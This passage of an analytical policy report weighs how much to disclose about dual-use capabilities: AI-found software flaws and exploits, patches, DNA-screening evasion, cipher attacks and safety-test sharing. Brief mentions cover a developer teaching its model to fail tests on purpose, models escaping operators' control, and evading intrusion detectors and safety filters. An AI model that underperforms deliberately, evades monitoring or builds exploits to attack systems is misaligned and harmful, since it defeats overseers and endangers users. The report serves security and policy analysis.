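The size of the jump depends on the test, from about tenfold on ExploitGym to about ninetyfold in the Firefox experiment. Anthropic also ran its own models, though ExploitBench's developers checked the results and transcripts. All three tests found a jump, so "our models find flaws but cannot exploit them" was a reasonable description of Anthropic's models in March but wrong by April. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for these skills. They came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. A developer may therefore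 find it hard to improve the defensive skill without also improving the offensive one.

Building exploits also helps defenders, because trying to build one shows how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets anyone on the internet take over certain servers. The team might have expected from reading the code that a standard protection would block any attack. It took a working exploit, built by the model, to show them that the protection did not apply to that part of the code. A defender who refuses to build exploits will misjudge some flaws, so building them does not prove hostile intent.

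A finished exploit does badly on every test for disclosure because it is a weapon as it stands, rivals can learn technique from it, and a patch can disable it. Anthropic published its scores but withheld the details of most of the exploits. Even a score is worth keeping secret only for a limited time, because once rivals have models at the level of Mythos Preview, they learn nothing new from evidence that one exists. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected such models to become widely available within six to twelve months.

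### Why a patch can help an attacker

Writing a patch is defensive, but publishing one also gives attackers what Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug". Attackers can compare the program before and after the repair to see which lines changed and work out what was wrong. They can then attack any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

To measure the danger, researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of the attempts succeeded. One complicated exploit, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Such work has historically taken a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw.

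ExploitBench measures something similar, because it gives the model a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch for the flaw. Mythos Preview's 21 successes out of 41 therefore give a rough idea of what an attacker with such a model could do after a patch appears.

A developer that shows a patch to a rival before its own customers have installed it exposes them to attack. But if a government updates its own networks before publishing the patch, a rival state's networks are open to attack until they catch up. The rival could reasonably see this as a threat, even though it has received a free repair. Giving both governments the patch at the same time would help, but each would then have the information it needs to attack the other's slower users.

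### Detecting intrusions and proving code correct

An intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack, such as an account that suddenly copies thousands of files. Its builders need to know what attacks look like, but the detector itself cannot break into anything. A rival that copies it can better protect its own networks. Almost all the risk of disclosing how it works is that attackers could evade it. An attacker who knows which signs raise an alarm can avoid them, and the same details can reveal which parts of a network nobody watches.

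A discloser could report how many simulated attacks its detector caught and keep its detection rules secret. This would support a claim about ability, and perhaps deter an attacker. A sceptical rival might reply that the discloser chose easy attacks. The discloser could answer this by letting an outsider choose the attacks, but the outsider would learn which ones succeeded.

Some defences still work when attackers understand them. Anyone can read the source code of the Linux kernel, including its protections. Mythos Preview found kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layers of defence. One of these layers places the kernel at a random position in memory, so an attacker who knows the design still has to find the position on each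 machine. When the model started from an ordinary user's account, it found the position by using a second flaw. Carlini and colleagues expect barriers of this kind to remain useful, but they expect protections that only make an attack tedious to weaken against models that can keep working through tedious steps.

Formal verification is the extreme case of a defence that does not rely on secrecy. Programmers use mathematics to prove that a program always behaves as its written specification requires. If the specification rules out a type of flaw, reading the proof gives an attacker no way to exploit that flaw. A rival can check the proof for itself, which makes the evidence unusually convincing, and copying the technique would make the rival's software safer.

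An attempt at a proof can fail because the program has a flaw, so a list of failed proofs could still help an attacker. A successful proof also protects only what it covers. The same is true of the guarantees built into some programming languages. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a virtual machine monitor (a program that keeps customers' workloads apart on shared computers) written in a language designed to prevent such flaws. The flaw was in a section where the programmer had switched off the language's guarantees, as software that deals directly with hardware must sometimes do. A published proof shows an attacker which parts of the program it doesn't cover, but a developer can usually accept that risk, since an attacker with the code could find those parts anyway.

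### The AI Cyber Challenge

The United States has already released powerful flaw-finding systems openly. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Teams built systems that used AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, contrast the newer contest with DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which automated systems defended their own software and attacked their opponents'. The newer contest dropped the attacks and rewarded repair most. A patch earned 3 to 6 points, and an input that proved a flaw existed, for example by crashing the program, earned 1 or 2. Systems scored more for fast answers and lost points for inaccurate ones. They could also earn points by judging whether a security warning was genuine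 and by correctly linking related findings.

In the semifinal, a system could submit patches only for flaws it had found itself, which held back systems that were good at repair but bad at finding flaws. The organisers changed this rule for the final, where they checked each patch against the proofs from every team.

Forty-two teams competed for seven places in the August 2025 final. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and each system had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credits. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that the AI models could not just recall the answers from training.

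DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent). Some reports give 70 planted flaws, a count that DARPA later corrected. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. Systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

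The average cost was about $152 per successful task, which could mean repairing a flaw, proving one or assessing a warning. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. It also shows that three of the 11 patches for real flaws came without an input that triggered the flaw, so a system can sometimes repair a flaw without first showing how to set it off. But DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, said that finding a flaw may help a system write a patch where other methods struggle. A developer that removed the ability to find flaws might therefore also lose some of the ability to repair them.

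DARPA promised to publish all seven systems as open-source software and released four on the day it announced the winners. This is the most complete disclosure possible under the copying test. The systems also fail the shared-skill test, because an input that crashes a program gives an attacker a useful starting point.

Open release was still easier to justify here than for Mythos Preview, for three reasons. The systems had to prove that flaws existed, which is well short of building complete exploits. Countermeasures were a minor concern, because an attacker who understands the tools cannot stop a hospital from using them to repair its software. The language models, the most powerful component, came from companies that already sold access to them, so DARPA was not giving rivals a new model.

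However, DARPA cannot recall copies of openly released code, whereas a company can withdraw access to its model. The code directs language models that users rent from outside companies, so someone could presumably connect it to a stronger model than those available in 2025. The tests therefore have to cover what a released tool could do with later models.

### Disease surveillance and DNA screening

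Disease surveillance looks for outbreaks in sources such as laboratory results and hospital records. People can detect a disease without knowing how to make it, so surveillance largely passes the shared-skill test. A state also benefits when a rival copies its methods, since outbreaks cross borders. The detailed data is sensitive because an attacker could use it to learn where monitoring is weak, and a rival government could use it to learn how well the health system copes under strain.

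Defence is much harder to separate from attack in protein design. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains that AI tools can design proteins that capture a dangerous agent so that a detector can find it, or that bind to a virus as a treatment. Somebody could use the same tools to design new toxins or variants that existing diagnostics miss.

Many companies that make DNA to order guard against this misuse with software that compares each order with known dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues tested this safeguard in a study published in *Science* in October 2025. According to *When AI Meets Biology*, an account by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, the team used AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of proteins of concern. Some of these got past the screening software. The researchers worked only on computers.

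The team treated the weakness as security researchers treat a previously unknown software flaw. The project began in late 2023 and stayed confidential for about two years. For ten months the team worked with partners to develop tests for the screening software and improve it. They published the work only after screening companies had widely adopted the improvements.

They then had to decide how much of the method to publish. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts they consulted wanted full openness, so that others could reproduce the work and build on it. Others wanted to hold more back. The team settled on tiered access:

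- Anyone can read the published paper, but the data and code sit in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
- A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS, a nonprofit biosecurity organisation, and gives a name, an affiliation and an intended use.
- Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty not to pass the material on.
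- The rules allow IBBIS to release material when the danger falls, and name a process for handing it to another organisation if IBBIS closes. An endowment pays for the programme.

The public learned that the weakness in DNA screening software existed and that companies had reduced it, but the materials most useful for exploiting it stayed restricted. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse such an arrangement. The approach suits DNA screening because fairly few companies run the software, whereas other software makers may have to wait for millions of users to install a repair.

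A later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gives some support to the claim that the repairs worked. It tested four updated screening tools on short fragments of AI-altered sequences. Two of them reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) without further changes, and the other two improved after an upgrade. The study still recommends new approaches to screening, on the grounds that the design tools will probably keep improving.

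Tiered access is less certain to work between rival states. A government may not trust a foreign committee to judge its scientists fairly, and the committee may be unable to tell a university laboratory from a military one. But states may worry less about each other in biology than in cyber work. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) point out in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* that a state can make any DNA it wants without outside help. They see the main problem as stopping dangerous abilities from spreading to others, an aim that rival governments can share.

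SecureDNA, a system for screening DNA orders, shows how international partners can cooperate on a tool and still protect its most sensitive part. The team includes researchers from American, European, Israeli and Chinese institutions, and they tested it on orders from the United States, Europe and China. Someone who knew exactly which sequences SecureDNA looks for could try to evade it, so it uses cryptography to hide the list. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* adds that encryption also stops people from mining the database for dangerous sequences. IBBIS offers its screening software as open source.

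Hiding the list also helps with the reserve test. Baum and colleagues suggest that a country could one day use the system to screen for a new threat without publicly acknowledging it. Other countries would gain some protection without learning what its scientists had discovered.

### Missile warning, military decisions and AI safety

Missile-warning systems use satellites and radar to detect launches. Detection destroys nothing, but the same sensors may help a military aim its own weapons. A state can gain by showing that its warning works, since a rival then has less hope of a successful surprise attack. The rival would gain much more from knowing the sensors' blind spots and how the software distinguishes a missile from a false alarm. The Flight 007 intercepts suggest a compromise in which a state releases evidence about one event that reveals little about the rest of the system.

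Military decision support software, which summarises information for commanders and suggests what to do, does poorly on all four tests. Planning a defence takes much the same skill as planning an attack, and a rival that understood the software could copy it or feed it misleading information. A realistic demonstration would also expose the owner's plans and forces. The owner may do better to make a claim about how the software is configured, such as that it cannot launch a weapon, but would still need to prove this.

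Some AI safety methods are safer to disclose than others. Tests that show when a model might deceive its operators can help every developer avoid an accident. Techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful to an army. People who know the exact rules of a filter that blocks dangerous requests can look for ways around it, as they can with an intrusion detector. Joint safety research can also expose a developer's other secrets.

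The ratings in the table show how much concern each test raises if the rival sees how a capability works as well as its results. They are judgements, and better models or new countermeasures could change them.

| Capability | Shared skill | Copying | Countermeasures | Reserve | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | High | Medium | Low | High | Show past finds after users install the repairs. Attackers need the same skill, and the number found hints at the number withheld. |
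| Building exploits | High | High | High | High | Show scores at most. A working exploit is a weapon, and a patch can disable it. |
| Writing patches | Medium | Low | High until users install them | Medium | Show patches late. Attackers can use a new patch to locate the flaw in systems without it. |
| Detecting intrusions | Low | Low | High | Medium | Show success rates and hide the rules. An attacker who knows the rules can avoid an alarm. |
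| Proving code correct | Low | Low | Low | Low | Easiest to show. The protection does not depend on secrecy, though failed proofs can point to flaws. |
| Disease surveillance | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Share methods and limit detailed data. The data can expose gaps in monitoring. |
| Protein design | High | High | Low | Medium | Restrict the tools and show selected benefits. The tools can design treatments or toxins. |
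| DNA-order screening | Low | Low | High | Medium | Share the software and hide the list of dangerous sequences. Knowing the list helps people evade it. |
| Missile warning | Low | Medium | High | High | Show evidence from single events. Details of the sensors would help a rival hide a launch. |
| Military decision support | High | Medium | High | High | Show limits on its use, if anything. A demonstration can expose plans and ways to mislead the software. |
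| AI safety methods | Medium | Medium | High for filters, low for most others | Medium | Decide method by method. Accident prevention helps everyone, while better control also helps military users. |

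## Publishing results while withholding the method

A discloser that knows how sensitive its capability is must still decide how much to publish. Anthropic had five options for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, listed here from least to most revealing:

1. A bare claim that the model finds serious flaws in operating systems. A rival has no way to check it.
2. A score, such as several dozen findings in a thousand runs. The rival learns how strong the ability is, if it trusts whoever ran the test.
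3. A list of repaired flaws. Anyone can confirm each one in an old copy of the software.
4. A commitment to be opened later. The developer publishes a short fingerprint of a secret report now, and the report itself after the repair.
5. A full technical account, with the instructions, code and reasoning behind the discovery. Other researchers can check the work and, with a similar model, repeat it.

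A commitment reveals less on the day it appears than a list of repaired flaws does, but it comes later in the order because the developer is promising to reveal flaws that are still secret.

### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic used the first four options on 7 April 2026. In their technical post, Carlini and colleagues published scores, costs and the general search procedure, and gave a nearly full account of how a few flaws worked in OpenBSD, FreeBSD and the video library FFmpeg.

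They withheld nearly everything else because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. They gave no technical details of the browser exploits and did not name the virtual machine monitor in which the model had found a memory flaw.

Withholding a product's name may protect it less than it seems to. The team disclosed that the virtual machine monitor was in commercial use and written in a memory-safe language, and few products fit that description. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a public record launched later, lists a similar flaw in Firecracker, one such product. Whether or not it is the same flaw, an attacker in April could have used the team's description to draw up a short list of products to examine.

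To show how well the model builds difficult exploits, Carlini and colleagues published two that relied on Linux flaws patched more than a year earlier. The exploits also need a permission that is switched off on most well-secured machines. The patches and this restriction made the exploits fairly safe to publish, but the age of the flaws made them weaker evidence, because the model could have learned about the flaws in training. In a few other tests on known Linux flaws, it had referred to exploit guides that were already public. Carlini and colleagues doubted that memory explained the two published exploits, since the model had written equally sophisticated ones for new flaws, but they could not publish those exploits.

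The claim that attracted the most attention, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, was partly a projection. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Anthropic reasoned that if this rate held, the model had found over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. However, Anthropic had first sent reviewers the flaws that looked most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample.

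### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Anthropic was following a common practice in software security called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. The company had set out its rules a month earlier in *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026):

- Anthropic aims to share details publicly after 90 days or once a patch is out, whichever comes first. It usually waits another 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
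- A maker that is close to a repair can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the target falls to 7 days.
- If a maker does not reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, and publishes when the time runs out.
- A human researcher normally confirms each finding, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace that the maker can handle.

Anthropic's default deadline gives a rival a rough date by which to expect evidence, although Anthropic can change the timetable when a repair is unusually complex. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* leaves timelines open-ended by default, and under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI will usually publish only with the software maker's consent. This is easier on the people who maintain the software, but a rival can never tell whether the evidence is late.

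The people who have to make the repairs are already struggling. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes a message from Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629 of them. If a deadline expires before a flaw is repaired, whoever promised to publish must either break that promise or expose users.

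### How a hash commitment works

A commitment lets a developer leave a dated record of a flaw while its details stay secret. Suppose a developer has a report $m$, which reads "Program P crashes if the user name is longer than 4,096 characters." The developer picks a long random number $r$, joins it to the report, and computes

$$C = H(r \,\|\, m).$$

Here $\|$ means "joined end to end", and $H$ is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The developer publishes only $C$. After the maker repairs the program, the developer publishes $r$ and $m$, and anyone can run the same procedure on them and check that the result is $C$. Changing one character of the report would produce a different fingerprint.

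The random number $r$ stops a rival from checking guesses about the report against its fingerprint. Without it, a rival that suspected a flaw of this type could write the same sentence for every combination of 500 programs and 10,000 possible lengths. A laptop can compute all five million fingerprints in seconds, and a match would reveal the flaw. If $r$ is 256 random bits long, the rival would also have to guess $r$ from about $10^{77}$ possible values.

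The developer cannot easily swap in another report later, because it would need two different documents with the same fingerprint. For SHA-3-224, the function Anthropic used in April, the best general method for finding such a pair takes about $2^{112}$ attempts.

Carlini and colleagues published fifteen such fingerprints, including ones for browser exploits, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries. They promised to replace each fingerprint with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August.

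They described each fingerprint as the hash of a document and did not mention adding a random number. They relied on fingerprints being hard to reverse, which does not protect a document that a rival can guess. The risk is probably small, since nobody is likely to guess several pages of prose or exploit code word for word. But anyone who obtained a leaked copy could confirm it was genuine.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries in November. *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each fingerprint, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description and a second fingerprint for the exploit code. Again, the list does not include a random number. A full entry has enough detail to be hard to guess, but many blank fields would make it easier.

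### What a commitment proves

An opened commitment proves that the developer had the report by the date outsiders first saw the fingerprint. Outsiders should rely on their own copies for that date, because the ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the fingerprint.

A commitment proves nothing about its contents until the developer opens it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their files "could be empty". An unopened commitment is therefore poor evidence for deterrence, at least until the developer has opened enough earlier ones to earn some trust.

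Even an opened commitment does not show how the developer found the flaw. A human expert might have found it, or the developer might have bought it. The commitment also does not show who else received the report or what other flaws the developer knows about.

A developer could also publish many fingerprints and reveal only the findings that make it look good. Anthropic limits this by keeping every fingerprint in the ledger and marking those it withdraws. But if it withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, outsiders see only the fingerprint and a date, so they cannot tell whether the report was mistaken or the company decided to keep a real flaw secret.

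### Doubts about the claims

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier and Lie (2026) complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model raised false alarms, and Schneier and Lie wanted independent audits and overall performance figures. They also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. That weakens the claim that Mythos Preview is unique, though a flaw is easier to find once its location is published.

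*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a strongly sceptical blog post, says the model's full 244-page safety document gave neither a count of newly found flaws nor a false-alarm rate.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already public, did about as well as Mythos on most cyber tests. It adds that those tests do not measure the ability Anthropic called new, finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A list of real flaws that other people have confirmed is better evidence of that ability than a test score.

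Anthropic has since published more of this evidence. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent as real. That partly answers the complaint, but Anthropic engaged the firms and prioritized the most serious findings. The model had also filtered its own reports before anyone else saw them, at least under the procedure described in April. The figure therefore does not give the false-alarm rate of the raw output, which Schneier and Lie had asked for. The 629 patches are stronger evidence because maintainers thought those reports worth acting on.

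Some confirmation also came from companies in Project Glasswing, the programme through which selected organisations use the model. At first they had to keep their findings within the programme. According to Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens*, partners had asked for this confidentiality and Anthropic later relaxed it. Quartz (2026) reports that Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks credited the model with finding more flaws than their usual processes could have found. Both had agreed to work with Anthropic, but they were judging flaws in their own products.

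In June, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, made a more specific criticism in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He found only 27 repaired flaws in the ledger, and ten others that had passed the 90-day mark without Anthropic revealing them. The well-known FreeBSD flaw from the April announcement was missing, though it was in the public record by November. He also thought that the 90-day and 45-day rules contradicted each other. They can be reconciled if Anthropic publishes an outline first and the full details later, but a rival should not have to work this out for itself.

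### Can a rival estimate the unrepaired flaws?

The main objection to publishing repaired flaws comes from the reserve test, since the list may hint at how many more the discloser holds. Suppose the discloser lists $R$ repaired flaws, and these make up a share $q$ of all the flaws it has found. The number left unrepaired is

$$U = R\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

A rival can learn $R$, the number of repaired flaws, from a list, but not $q$, the share of discovered flaws that have been repaired. If $R$ is 629, the number still unrepaired, $U$, is 629 if the discloser's targets have repaired half of what it found, and about 62,000 if they have repaired 1 percent. A range that wide is of little use to the rival, so the objection is weak against a list published alone.

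The argument is much stronger against what Anthropic did, because the company also published the totals. Of the 5,087 flaws reported, 629 were known to be patched, which leaves 4,458, though some of those reports may be false alarms. The outside firms had also confirmed up to 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported, and tens of thousands of other candidates remained unchecked. If 94.2 percent of all 37,966 candidates were real, about 35,000 flaws would remain unpatched. That estimate is probably too high, because reviewers saw the most serious findings first and the confirmed total includes duplicates.

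Garrity counted 23,019 candidate flaws in June, of which 1,596 had reached maintainers. By November, the number of unreported candidates had grown from about 21,400 to 32,900, so the model was producing them faster than people could report them.

The dashboard covers only open-source software, so these totals exclude the flaws Anthropic had found in closed-source browsers and operating systems. They also exclude what partners find in their own systems. TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds* reports that the internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

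The large backlog suited Anthropic's aim of warning software makers, but it would not reassure a rival. The ledger omits a project's name until the disclosure period ends, so a rival learns that there are many flaws but not which projects have them.

A discloser can answer some of the doubts without revealing its totals. An outside firm could check a random sample of findings and publish only the percentage that were real. The discloser can also hide the number of flaws by publishing a single fingerprint that covers every report. To make it, the discloser combines the reports' fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the discloser open one report later and prove that it was in the original set without opening the others, but outsiders can't see how many reports remain sealed.

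### The attacks on HAWK and AES

In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods and withheld almost nothing. Its post *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found both.

HAWK is a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to resist attack by quantum computers. In May, NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round of its selection process, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find a hidden transformation between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would speed up an attack by reducing the problem to a lattice of about half the dimension. Nobody had found such a symmetry until Mythos Preview did, as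 part of about 60 hours of work that cost roughly $100,000.

The expected number of steps needed to break HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had provided as a target, fell from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remain impractical to attack. The designers could restore the intended strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK would then lose much of its appeal.

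AES is the most widely used cipher of its kind. The version that Mythos Preview studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure its safety margin. The model sped up the best known attack on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack still requires the target to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice with the same key, which is impossible in practice.

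Anthropic released papers on both attacks, along with demonstration code for the HAWK attack. For AES, it also published the researcher's prompts with their original spelling mistakes and a record of the model's reasoning as it reached the key idea. It had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and it notified NIST's public mailing list when it released the results.

Anthropic said it was open about the attacks because neither affected any system in use. No customer had to install a fix, so attackers had no period in which to exploit the details. NIST also publishes candidate schemes so that people can look for weaknesses before anyone depends on them. Keeping the HAWK attack secret would have risked letting a weak scheme become a standard.

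Publishing the method was also necessary to make the AES result believable. Nobody can run that attack, so experts have to check the argument on paper, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to gain confidence in it. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack is far easier to verify, because anyone can run the code against the weakened version in a few hours. Anthropic could have proved that result without publishing the method, by forging a signature for a new HAWK-256 public key supplied by a sceptic.

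Testing whether a result affects systems in use does not show whether its method is safe to disclose. Both attacks built on published research, and the AES researcher sent only three substantive prompts over three days, mainly urging the model to keep looking for something new. A rival with a comparable model could reuse this approach on a cipher that people rely on, just as it could reuse the procedure for finding software flaws. Anthropic expects language models to find weaknesses in ciphers less studied than AES.

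Anthropic left open what researchers should do if a model breaks a cipher that is in use. A 90-day disclosure deadline suits software that its maker can patch. Replacing a cipher takes far longer, and NIST's work on quantum-resistant standards has already taken nearly a decade. Researchers could record the discovery in a sealed commitment in the meantime. Announcing the break without the method would still be dangerous if the announcement named the cipher, because every capable rival would know where to look.

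### Reporting to one's own government first

Anthropic gave the US government advance copies of both cryptography results. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would make such early reporting routine. Developers and independent researchers would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies able to prepare a defence. Some reporting could be mandatory. The proposal covers only American companies and the American government, and leaves international arrangements for later work.

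An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created some similar arrangements, which are voluntary. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The National Security Agency (NSA) runs classified tests of the models, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The order also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the clearinghouse will coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

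Early reporting gives defenders time to prepare, but the test results remain classified, so a rival has little more than a claim. The rival can read the order and see which models eventually come out. It may also notice a sudden wave of patches, or a public instruction from CISA to fix a particular program.

The arrangement may make a defensive claim harder to believe. The NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so a rival would fear that the agency might exploit a flaw it learns about before the patch. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a cryptographic commitment to each flaw on the day it reports the flaw to the government, then opening the commitment after the repair. The rival would learn the minimum time the flaw had stayed secret, but not whether anyone had used it during that time.

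## Exchanging test results and testing methods

Governments that test AI models in secret can still exchange some of what they learn. An institute such as AISI holds several kinds of information, and a rival would learn something different from each: overall scores, the procedures used to produce them, the test questions, and sometimes reports of incidents in which a model did harm or escaped its operators' control.

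### What each exchange gives away

An overall score reveals the least. On a test of 200 questions, the total can take only 201 values, whereas the full list of right and wrong answers shows where the model is weak. A rival that has run the same test on its own models can still use the total to compare itself with the discloser. That comparison may lead a government that is behind to speed up, or one that is ahead to lose interest in negotiating. Rivals could hide the size of the gap by reporting only whether each model passed an agreed threshold, such as completing a simulated attack in half of its attempts. This would be enough to warn rivals when a model passes, but would offer little reassurance when one fails.

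Rules for reporting results, such as stating the model version, the number of attempts and the token budget, help each side interpret the other's scores without making anyone's model stronger. Elicitation methods are riskier to share because they can also improve a rival's models. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks. Evaluators find the phrase useful, and some developers now include it in their models' system prompts. The example also shows how quickly a method can spread once it is published. A government therefore gives up much less by sharing a technique its rival will soon read about than by sharing one that only its own testers know.

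A rival that obtains the test questions can train its model on them, after which a high score proves only that the model has seen the answers. An institute could guard against this by dividing its questions at random, sharing one half, and keeping the other half to run itself on the rival's public models. Suppose each half has 100 questions and a model gets about half of them right. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is

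$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.07,$$

so chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 14 percentage points only one time in twenty. A much higher score on the shared half would suggest that the developer had trained on it. This check catches a developer that wants its model to look strong. It would miss one that had taught its model to fail on both halves.

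An incident report describes a real event, so it can reveal what a model is able to do, which safeguard failed, whose systems the model entered and how long its owner took to notice. The rival needs some details at once, such as whether the incident is over and which internet addresses to block, but it rarely needs the exploit code or the full logs that quickly.

### Why questions about weapons are the most sensitive

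Bucknall and colleagues name tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area where cooperation could leak national security information. Testers need the right answers for grading, so the answer key is a partial set of instructions for a weapon. The questions are revealing even without the key, because a useful test concentrates on the steps where people without expert help get stuck. A weapons programme would learn from a list of those steps where to put its effort. A rival would also learn which weapons the testers' government fears most, and something about how much its scientists know.

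These questions stay dangerous for much longer than questions about software, because software flaws can be patched, while the chemistry of a nerve agent doesn't change. A good test can also help a weapons programme measure its progress. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a numerical test of a dangerous capability gives anyone trying to build that capability a target.

The risk of sharing test questions depends on the rival. The United States and China already have nuclear weapons, so neither needs the other's questions to build a first bomb, but a question drawn from classified design work could reveal how one side's weapons function. In biology, the greater worry is probably that the questions would leak from one of the governments to a group that has no biological weapons.

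Testers can reveal less by using harmless stand-ins, such as asking a model to plan work on a safe microbe that requires the same laboratory skills as a dangerous one. A stand-in still shows roughly which skills matter, and a sceptical rival may doubt that it predicts performance on the real task. Governments could instead keep their questions secret and exchange only broad results, but each would then have to trust the other's test. Running secret questions on a secret model inside sealed hardware might avoid the choice between revealing questions and trusting a rival's test, but the technology is at an early stage.

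### Four areas of safety research

Bucknall and colleagues asked how risky it is for rivals to cooperate on AI safety in general, not just on testing. Such cooperation is already common among academics. Since 2017, China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

The paper considers four risks of joint work between rivals. Joint work may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, because a technique that makes models safer can also make them more capable or easier to deploy. It may help the rival in particular catch up. It may expose secrets about other technology, since studying what AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it may let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor (a hidden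 means of access) in shared software. The paper then assesses four areas of research for these risks.

| Area | Advances capabilities in general | Advances the rival's | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification mechanisms:** ways to confirm claims about a system or its hardware | Unlikely, unless the method uncovers something new about the system | Avoidable if the parties check only what all of them already know | Possible, through details of chips or the security of data centres | A backdoor could let a partner fake compliance |
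| **Protocols:** written procedures and standards | Unlikely, as they codify existing knowledge | Minimal on topics that all parties understand | Little, unless the protocol is very detailed | No direct access to systems, but a state may bend a standard to its advantage |
| **Infrastructure:** shared computers and software | Possible, though the addition may be small | Less likely, because all partners can use it and watch its use | Possible where it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
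| **Evaluations:** methods of testing models | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a hard benchmark | Possible through elicitation methods and measures of progress | High for cyber-attack tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared questions, higher when partners gain access to each other's models |

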